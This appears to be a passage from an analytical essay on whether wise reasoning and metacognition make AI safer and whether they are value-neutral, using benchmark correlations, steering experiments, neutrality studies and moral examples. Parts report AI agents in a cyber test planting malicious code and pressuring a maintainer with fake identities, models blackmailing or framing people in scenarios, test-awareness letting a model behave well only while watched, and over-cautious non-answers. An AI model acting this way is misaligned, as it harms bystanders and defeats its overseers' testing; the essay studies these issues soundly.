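This example uses five invented models and two invented benchmarks. One benchmark scores wise reasoning about dilemmas, and the other measures how often a model refuses to help with fraud. Ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Capability | Wise reasoning | Refuses fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 (1) | 78 (2) | 70 (5) |
| B | 2.3 (2) | 81 (1) | 88 (2) |
| C | 0.4 (3) | 66 (3) | 75 (4) |
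| D | −1.9 (4) | 60 (4) | 91 (1) |
| E | −4.9 (5) | 49 (5) | 82 (3) |

Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. For wise reasoning, only A and B swap ranks, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For refusing fraud, Σ*d*² is 30 and ρ is −0.5.

The correlation of 0.9 means that someone who already knows how capable these models are learns little more from their wisdom scores. A developer who announced a higher wisdom score as a safety improvement might only have built a more capable model. Wise reasoning may still be useful for safety, since the more capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes. Ren and colleagues conclude that if a benchmark like this measures something valuable, the remaining problems on it will probably shrink as models improve, and safety researchers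 should work on other problems.

The correlation between wisdom and capability also does not show that wise reasoning helps with harmful goals. Taller children tend to read better because they are older, not because height helps them read. Similarly, wisdom and capability might rise together only because the same companies spend money on both. To find out whether wise reasoning serves any goal, whether honest or dishonest, researchers would have to strengthen it in one model without changing anything else, then give that model both kinds of task.

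A low correlation also proves little by itself, because a benchmark that assigned random scores would have one too. With only five models, a correlation of −0.5 or lower would turn up more than a fifth of the time even if their order on the fraud test were pure chance.

### Knowing, behaving and being calibrated

Ren and colleagues tested models that are now old, but their results are still instructive. Scores on a benchmark of everyday moral knowledge had an 82% correlation with capability. Scores on two benchmarks of behaviour, where higher also meant safer, correlated negatively with capability. More capable models tended to do more harm in text-based adventure games (−50%) and to repeat the answer a user preferred more often (−67%). Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that scores on behavioural tests will always diverge from capability in this way.

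Their results on calibration bear directly on intellectual humility. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Another, calibration error, compares stated confidence only with how often the model is right. Lower is better on both. Take three invented models:

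| Model | Right | Stated confidence | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able and modest | 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Able and overconfident | 90% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weak and modest | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 |

The Brier score ranks the overconfident model well above the weak but well-calibrated one because it also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that, among chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. A test of humility could therefore look like a safety benchmark or a capability benchmark, depending on which metric it uses.

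Liu and colleagues describe a ratio that psychologists use for a similar purpose. One number, *d*′, measures how well someone does a task, and another, meta-*d*′, measures how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Dividing meta-*d*′ by *d*′ shows how good her self-monitoring is for her level of ability. If a stronger model has a *d*′ of 2, a weaker one has a *d*′ of 1, and both have a meta-*d*′ of 1, the stronger model's ratio is 0.5 and the weaker one's is 1.

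These measures show that humility can vary independently of ability. This only partly supports the case that wise reasoning is a safety property, because a skill that is separate from ability can still serve any aim. For example, Stefan's fraud is more likely to succeed if the agent knows exactly how sure it is that the insurer will not notice.

### Later tests of the benchmarks

More recent work casts doubt on whether safety benchmarks measure one thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on one well-known bias test correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias tests. Whether a new wisdom benchmark correlated with "safety" would therefore depend heavily on which safety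 benchmark the researchers chose.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with refusing disguised harmful requests. With 40 models instead of 21, the −0.44 correlation shrank to −0.16. So general knowledge does not consistently make models safer or more dangerous. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar, which may reflect how the developers trained them.

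The study also shows that results from a handful of models can be misleading. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' work appeared to carry out more harmful tasks themselves (−0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. How well a model judged other agents' behaviour was almost no help in predicting its own.

The scoring rules are also a problem. On the test of judging records, a model that called every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. A wisdom test that gave points for every admission of doubt would similarly reward constant hedging. The test of harmful tasks, by contrast, counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so better reasoning could lower a model's safety score just by helping its harmful plans succeed.

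The closest evidence on wise reasoning is that *MoReBench* scores correlate very weakly with scores in maths or coding. By Ren and colleagues' test, this counts against calling wise reasoning a general capability, but only if the benchmark measures more than whether a response mentions the obvious points.

### Changing metacognition from the inside

In their survey, Liu and colleagues find no agreed definition of metacognition in language models. Researchers often use the word for any step in which a model reviews and revises its answer, and researchers disagree about whether models really monitor themselves. Liu and colleagues list benefits including better performance, faster learning, reliability, cooperation with people and fewer invented answers. Metacognition may also help models improve themselves. Most of these benefits would be welcome in an agent that orders medicine, but several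 would also make a badly motivated AI more dangerous. Some models also reinforce their errors when they reflect on them.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tried to change such states directly. They gave models the same questions with different introductions, such as "You are a mathematical expert" or a warning that the model was small and often made mistakes. They calculated a direction in the model's internal activity that separated the two cases, then pushed the activity along or against this direction while the model solved maths problems.

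On a set of only 16 questions, a model with 14 billion parameters got four right (25%) when pushed toward low self-assessed ability, six (38%) when left alone, and seven (44%) when pushed toward high self-assessed ability. It also hedged less when pushed toward high self-assessed ability. A model about twice the size got one fewer answer right with that same push than when left alone.

If the first result holds up, some models would solve more problems by doubting themselves less, so humility is not always an advantage. The experiment provides much less evidence about safety. Li and colleagues also steered the models' sense of risk, but they scored it by counting cautious features such as disclaimers and advice to consult a professional. An agent could raise that score by adding "please verify" to every fraudulent claim. The tasks also gave the models no opportunity to do harm.

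Another state they studied is awareness of being tested. An AI with bad aims could use this awareness to behave well until the test is over, so better self-monitoring might make safety tests less reliable. Li and colleagues could detect this state almost perfectly in the larger models of one family, but their prompts said outright that someone would score the answer, and a disguised test is harder to notice.

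### Training with reasons

The most encouraging evidence that reasoning improves conduct comes from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios. In these scenarios the AI could, for example, blackmail someone or frame them for a crime to achieve its goal. The researchers trained copies of the model on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved:

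| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| An AI behaves well and explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| An AI gives users advice on ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The model learned rather little from examples of good behaviour alone, but a lot when the examples included reasons. The advice examples worked even though none showed the AI itself facing temptation. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the model gives a user, not the private reasoning that some models write before they answer.

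This is weaker evidence that wise reasoning is a safety property than it first appears, because the reasons were not neutral between aims. In the final rewrite, a model revised each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Without that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, close to its starting rate.

The rewrite may have improved the quality of the advice as well as its values, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. To do so, researchers would need another set of advice that was equally thoughtful, humble and attentive to other viewpoints, but written to fit different values or none in particular. If that advice also worked, the improvement would be due to good reasoning. Until someone runs that test, the results show that teaching a model the reasons for good conduct can improve its conduct,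 but not that it teaches the model to reason well regardless of the aim.

### Judging an act harmful and refraining from it

An AI that can tell that an act is harmful may still commit it. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026 shows what such an act could look like. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that the agents involved were built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. During a test, agents tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges (quoted in Willison, 2026). The unsanctioned attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, caused no real-world harm.

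Suppose researchers asked one of these models, outside the task, whether pressing a stranger to accept malicious code is harmful, and it answered yes. At least two things could explain why the agent acted against this answer. It may never have checked, during the task, whether its actions were harmful. That would be a failure of metacognition, and a built-in pause for reflection might correct it. Or it may have had the answer available and given it too little weight. Researchers could look for evidence by telling the agent, during the task, that its target was a real person with no part in the test. If it carried on, the second explanation would be more likely, and a pause would help only if the agent gave enough weight to the harm it recognized.

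The incident is hard to reconcile with one of Johnson and colleagues' reassurances, that in the medium term AI will remain a tool for people to use and will not act autonomously. These agents were supposed to be tools in a test, but they pressured a stranger without being told to.

### Errors, misunderstandings and bad aims

In their glossary, Johnson and colleagues divide the failures that safe AI should avoid into incompetence and malevolence. Wise reasoning helps most with incompetence. An agent that knows its limits and checks for absurd results will probably order fewer fatal doses, whatever values its developers hold. Wise reasoning also helps with badly worded instructions if the agent is already trying to do what people mean. If the agent has bad aims, wise reasoning may do nothing or may make matters worse.

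Whether wiser reasoning lowers total harm then depends on how common bad aims are. Suppose 1,000 care homes use the ordering agent. Wiser reasoning cuts the yearly cost of errors in each honest home from £2,000 to £500, but it raises yearly fraud in each dishonest home from £20,000 to £80,000.

| Dishonest homes | Errors avoided | Extra fraud | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £1,485,000 | £600,000 | falls by £885,000 |
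| 50 | £1,425,000 | £3,000,000 | rises by £1,575,000 |

The two effects balance at about 24 dishonest homes. Wise reasoning makes this system of care homes safer overall if there are fewer, and more dangerous if there are more, although the agent's skills are the same either way. If an AI's own aims were bad, the losses could be far larger, so even a small chance of such aims might outweigh the benefit of avoiding many errors.

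The figures would change if the agent refused to prepare false claims. Better reasoning could help it spot them, but the agent would also need a reason to refuse and some idea of what counts as fraud. If Stefan insists that charging for a medicine a resident declined to take is normal practice, the agent needs a view about whether he is right in order to turn him down.

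## Testing the proposed core for hidden values

Someone has to supply the agent's view of what counts as fraud. Defenders of a value-neutral core could accept this and still hold that the reasoning skills are neutral, so developers can agree on the skills now and argue about fraud later. Three questions drawn from the liberal debate help to check such a claim: in what sense is something neutral, whose views does it suit, and what does it leave undecided? The table applies these questions to the six strategies that Johnson and colleagues list.

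| Strategy | In which sense neutral? | Who could accept it? | What does it leave undecided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Aim and justification, if it concerns facts | Nearly everyone, unless it extends to moral convictions | How sure one may be that something is wrong |
| Scenario flexibility | Aim and justification | Nearly everyone | Which outcomes are bad enough to plan for |
| Context adaptability | Aim | People who allow exceptions to rules | Which differences between cases matter |
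| Perspective seeking | Aim | People who think outsiders may be worth hearing | Whose perspective to seek |
| Viewpoint balancing | Aim at most | People who think the interests can be traded | Whose interests count, and how much |
| Epistemic deference | Aim | People who trust the same experts | Who is an expert |

Humility about facts causes few disagreements about values. Nobody's values are offended when a doctor admits that she cannot tell whether a lump is cancerous, but many people would object to a scale that lowered her score for being certain that torture is wrong. The last three strategies depend much more on choices that someone has to make before the reasoning starts.

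### Whose views, whose interests, which experts

Suppose a town council asks an AI adviser whether to license an egg farm with 200,000 caged hens. The adviser consults the farmer, the people who want jobs there, shoppers, and the 150 residents who live downwind. A campaigner against cages objects that the adviser has left out the hens. Seeking more perspectives will not settle this, because the council and the campaigner disagree about who has a perspective worth considering. The adviser could ask a vet what distresses a hen, but it would first have to decide that a hen's distress matters.

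Balancing the interests requires at least a rough number. Suppose 300 people would each gain from the farm and the 150 people downwind would each lose about as much.

| Weight of one hen | People in favour | People and hens against | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 150 | License |
| 1/2,000 of a person | 300 | 250 | License |
| 1/1,000 of a person | 300 | 350 | Refuse |

The decision changes when a hen counts for about 1/1,333 of a person. Two councillors who value a hen above and below that figure could be equally humble, well informed and willing to listen. Johnson and colleagues preferred strategies to values partly because people disagree about matters like this, but their wise AI runs into the same disagreement as soon as it starts balancing viewpoints.

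The proposal to track each source's errors should help the adviser choose experts on how much ammonia will reach the school, since the council can measure the air once the farm opens. But no measurement will show that a philosopher was wrong to call the cages cruel. On that question the adviser has to choose experts by reputation, and the choice between a farming economist and a specialist in animal ethics may largely decide the answer.

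AI developers already make choices like this. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes how senior experts helped define political neutrality for AI responses. They agreed on a flowchart that sorts questions by type and applies different editorial standards to each. The standards closely resemble those of government agencies, political institutions and major news organisations. Many people distrust these institutions and would have picked other experts, although these are sensible places to look for experience. The paper does not claim that its standards are the only or best ones.

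### A believer, an abolitionist and a commander

Even if the core depends on outside values, it might still be a fair way to judge most people. We can test this with three hypothetical people who seem to fit it badly.

Yusuf, a shopkeeper, needs £15,000 for new stock, and his bank offers him a cheap loan. He believes that God forbids interest, and no calculation would change his mind. He would lose points on Grossmann's questionnaire for not examining whether he might be wrong and for not seeking a compromise. Yet he reasons carefully about what religious law requires. He isn't sure whether it allows a contract in which a bank buys the stock and sells it to him later at a higher price. He asks two religious scholars, who disagree, and thinks about how his case differs from the ones they cite.

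All this counts in Yusuf's favor under the core if the prohibition is treated as fixed. An AI adviser could treat it that way without believing in revelation, much as an accountant can respect a client's refusal to invest in tobacco. The common wisdom model accommodates believers less well. According to Kristjánsson and colleagues, its creators deliberately cut wisdom's links to religious foundations, partly because they doubted that anyone could measure the "metaphysical or divine". Kristjánsson and colleagues reply to critics of this choice that the model still has room for people who look beyond themselves to other people, though not for those who look to something higher. Yusuf does both, but he refuses the loan because he looks to something higher.

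But respecting every religious law would go too far. Another father may believe that God forbids the blood transfusion his young son needs. An adviser that treated this law as fixed too would help him find a hospital willing to let the boy die. To respect Yusuf's law and resist this one, the adviser's designers need to know which laws deserve respect, and they can't learn that from any of the six strategies.

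The abolitionist is a harder case. In 1850 a politician asks Hannah, who lives in Boston, to support a bill that would pay slaveholders and free enslaved children when they turn 25. She refuses because she thinks nobody may own another person for even one more day. She understands the slaveholders well, including their debts and their fear of revolt. She could be wrong about tactics if the bill is the quickest way to free anyone. But even if the bill has no better chance of passing than the immediate abolition she wants, a scale that gives points for seeking a solution that works for both sides would lower her score.

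The core can judge Hannah correctly only with a moral judgment that it does not contain. A defender could appeal to context adaptability, since some situations do not call for compromise, but would then need a way to identify those situations. The dispute over slavery had sincere people on both sides and a great deal at stake, like many disputes in which people ought to compromise. It differed from them because slavery is a grave injustice. Stephen Douglas could also have claimed to be adapting to context, since he thought a divided country needed a settlement.

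Perspective seeking offers a better repair. Enslaved people far outnumbered slaveholders, so an adviser that consulted them and counted everyone equally would be unlikely to recommend keeping them enslaved for the slaveholders' sake. But the slaveholders denied that enslaved people counted equally, so this repair also brings in a moral premise, one that is easy to overlook because nearly everyone now accepts it.

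The core handles the case of Captain Reyes better. A fast boat that doesn't answer the radio will reach her warship in twenty seconds. She cannot consult anyone, so a coder who counted the perspectives she mentioned would give her a low score. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar criticism of questionnaires that ignore whether a strategy such as humility suits the situation. It also notes that researchers have begun to study when features of wisdom do harm. Johnson and colleagues hold that human metacognition serves largely to save scarce mental resources. On their account, Reyes can be wise by recognising that she has no time to think and relying on a rule from her training.

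She still has to decide when she has watched long enough. Suppose the boat is either attacking, and will kill forty of her crew if she holds fire, or carrying six fishermen, who will die if she shoots. If *p* is the chance of an attack, holding fire leads to 40*p* deaths on average and shooting leads to 6(1 − *p*). Assuming every life has the same weight, she should shoot when the first number is larger, which happens when *p* is above 6/46, or about 13%.

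| How she weighs lives | Shoot if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|
| Her crew count twice | 7% |
| Everyone counts equally | 13% |
| The fishermen count five times | 43% |

If the chance is 20%, an officer who gives civilians five times the weight will keep watching, while the other two will shoot. All three know equally well how little time they have.

### The standard behind a resolution

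The cases of the hens, slavery and the approaching boat all present the same difficulty. Johnson and colleagues define conflict resolution as a process that selects the best strategy when several conflict, and "best" implies a standard. If all values shared a common measure, the best option would be the one that scored highest on it. But they think people need wisdom partly because some values have no common measure.

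Philosophers call such values incommensurable but disagree about what it means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some use the word when people can rank two things but cannot measure how much better one is. Others reserve it for things that nobody can rank. Marta, choosing between lending money to her brother and buying a flat, might know that the flat matters more without being able to say how much more. But if the options have no ranking, even perfect reasoning cannot discover one.

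The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, considers failures of comparison more significant than the lack of a common scale. Her definition, which the blog post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* quotes, makes every comparison relative to a "covering consideration". The loan may be better than the flat for being a good sister and worse for financial security. Marta has mostly made her choice once she knows which consideration should govern it. She can be humble and consult everyone she knows and still not find out which one that is.

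Lapsley draws a bleaker conclusion from Kekes, that there is no neutral standpoint from which to compare conflicting values. He adds that compromise is sometimes impossible and that any choice will bring a sense of loss. Kristjánsson and colleagues raise a related problem for psychologists who want to replace practical wisdom with three separate strengths: prudence, judgment and perspective. They ask which one "calls the shots" when the three conflict. Perhaps the strengths could work together without a conductor, as a jazz group does, but psychologists would then have to explain how they coordinate. The six metacognitive strategies can conflict too. Deference might lead the council to accept the vet's opinion, while balancing would lead it to weigh that opinion against the farmer's. A seventh strategy for choosing between them would need its own standard for deciding which to follow.

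The folk theories that Grossmann and Weststrate describe could supply a standard, but Hannah and the slaveholders shared much of a culture and drew opposite standards from it.

Defenders of the core can reply that wise reasoning aims at the greatest possible clarity about a situation, as Johnson and colleagues describe it, rather than at a single correct answer. Clarity requires meeting some fairly neutral standards, such as accuracy and consistency, which Marta and her brother both accept. These standards rule out a decision based on a mistake about the bakery's debts. But even when both of them see everything clearly, Marta still has to choose whether to send the money.

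### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is a method of adjusting principles and particular judgments to fit each other. It could supply a standard without imposing one from outside, because it starts from what people already believe. Suppose Marta believes that family comes first, but doesn't think she should pay for her brother's holidays. She could decide that family comes first only in emergencies, and an AI could help her work this out without giving her any values of its own.

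This reply works well for one person's decision but less well for a dispute, because the result depends on where people start. Hannah starts from the conviction that nobody may own a person, and a slaveholder from the conviction that the law must protect his property. Each could make their beliefs more consistent and end up further from the other. When a principle and a judgment clash, people can revise either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, and the method does not determine which. Johnson and colleagues hope that people and AI will move toward a *shared* equilibrium, but then someone must decide whose convictions belong in it.

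### Agreement among the people affected

Perhaps the standard could be whatever people on each side would accept. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned this idea into a test for AI. They first rule out any answer if a different one would gain approval from one side without losing any from the other. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one is the one for which the two sides' approval is closest to equal.

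They took 200 questions on 20 divisive American issues from posts on Reddit and collected answers from five AI models. They also had GPT 5.4 argue for each side, and write balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about reasonable disagreement. Then 7,434 people gave their own positions on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average approval, from 0 to 1, for some of the answers:

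| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Both sides liked Grok's usual answers about equally, but both liked the balanced answers more. The balanced answer came closest to the researchers' ideal on 60% of the issues. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Encouragingly, people who disagree strongly about a policy can often agree that an AI has described it fairly.

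It is less encouraging where people think the other side deserves no hearing. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people disapproving of the other side being included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Hannah might have written the same about slavery. Most people would now say she was right and the voucher opponent was exaggerating, but both complaints would count the same in a measure of approval.

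The test also depends on who takes part. A survey of voters in 1850 would have been a search for an answer acceptable to both slaveholders and abolitionists, with enslaved people left out. People can also approve of an answer without agreeing on a decision. The balanced answers mostly avoided recommending anything, which suits a voter who will make up her own mind. The egg farm's neighbours might approve of a fair summary and still be furious when the council grants the licence.

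### Is approximate neutrality enough?

Some standards may be more neutral than others, even if none is perfectly neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, quoting Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They argue that complete neutrality is impossible because the ideal itself favours values such as tolerance, a moderate position is still a position, and doing nothing helps whoever is already stronger. They add that nobody can be sure of a decision's effects or the intentions behind it. This last argument is weaker, since it shows only that neutrality is hard to verify. They concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values like tolerance.

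They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. The table applies them to the widow, who asks an AI whether to give most of her savings to her church:

| Approach | What the AI or its developer does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to discuss the gift | She gets no help |
| Avoidance | Explains how charitable gifts work | She gets little help with the decision |
| Reasonable pluralism | Gives the case for and against | Someone decides which views are reasonable |
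| Output transparency | Advises waiting, and admits a bias toward caution | The advice may sway her anyway |
| Uniform neutrality | Gives believers and atheists the same answer | It ignores her faith |
| Reflective neutrality | Answers in line with her own values | It may reinforce her biases |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's general leanings | They still influence her |
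| Neutrality through diversity | She consults several systems with different leanings | They may contradict each other |

GPT's balanced answers were plainly more neutral than its partisan ones. But refusing to discuss the gift and reflecting the widow's own values are neutral in different respects, so it is hard to say whether one is more neutral than the other. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* makes a similar point, that no single number can define neutrality, and its flowchart ends in a yes-or-no verdict of "approximate neutrality".

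Approximating neutrality also means deciding where it should stop. Fisher and colleagues, who tested models that are now old, decided beforehand that questions about universal human rights should get a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 69% of its answers and avoided the question in another 17%. It is reasonable to count such responses as too cautious, but doing so exempts human rights from neutrality, much as the Berlin researchers exempted "certain universal values" from their relativism.

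An AI can also look neutral by giving useless answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes answers that list facts about both sides and conclude only that the matter "remains a significant debate". To discourage them, it scores helpfulness as well as neutrality, and says a good answer should combine the perspectives into a meaningful assessment. This is sensible, but to do it a model has to judge which considerations matter more, so it again needs a standard for weighing them.

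Approximate neutrality is therefore probably enough for an AI that explains a controversy to someone who will decide for herself, but not for an agent that has to act. The agent must either send a payment or not send it, and there is no balanced option in between. Neutrality between two people is also undesirable when one is cheating the other.

### Three designs for an adviser's assistant

Suppose the honest and the dishonest adviser both use the same AI assistant. The dishonest adviser asks for a letter that will get the widow to sign over her savings without realising it. The honest adviser asks whether he should carry out her wish to give most of them to her church. A designer could build the assistant in three ways:

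| Design | The dishonest adviser's letter | The honest adviser's question |
|---|---|---|
| Process alone | Writes it skilfully | Sets out the considerations |
| Process and a ban on harm and deceit | Refuses | Sets out the considerations, and will not mislead her |
| Process and a declared common good | Refuses | Recommends what seems best for everyone affected |

An assistant that relies on process alone takes the fewest sides, but someone still has to choose the perspectives and the experts. It also helps the dishonest adviser far more than the widow, who doesn't know there is anything to ask about. It gives the honest adviser a good list of considerations but no reason to prefer one to another. Almost half the scholars in Grossmann's 2021 survey considered morality necessary for wisdom, so they would presumably not call this assistant wise.

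The ban barely compromises neutrality in the case of the letter, since hardly anyone defends tricking a widow out of her savings. It compromises neutrality more when people disagree about what harm is. If the designer counts giving away one's savings as harm, the assistant will obstruct the widow's gift and override her faith. A ban only on harming other people without their consent avoids this. Hannah, who is hiding a man who has escaped from slavery, has good reason to lie to the slave catcher at her door, but an assistant under a strict ban on deceit would refuse to help her. An exception for lies that prevent a grave wrong would protect the man, but the designer would have to decide which wrongs are grave. Even a well-drafted ban gives the honest adviser little guidance, because both carrying out the widow's wish and gently questioning it are honest.

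A declared common good gives the assistant more guidance but requires it to take sides on more questions. The assistant might consider the people the church feeds, the care the widow may need at ninety, and the taxpayers who would pay for it if she had nothing left. It could then recommend a smaller gift. The widow may feel that it has treated an act of worship as a budgeting problem. The designer would also have to declare how much weight each of these interests receives.

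Declaring these values lets people vary them and compare the results. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) treats an AI system's ethical theory, standard of knowledge and rules of inference as settings that someone has to choose. The honest adviser could answer the widow's question twice, once with more weight on her security and once with more on her freedom to give, and show her where the recommendations differ. She could then see how much depends on the weighting, though neither weighting would be neutral.

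For the widow, the narrow ban seems the best default. It protects her from theft and lets her decide about the gift, though an adviser who wants to recommend a choice will have to rely on his own values or ask about hers. The ban helps the council much less, because its members disagree about whether keeping hens in cages is a harm.
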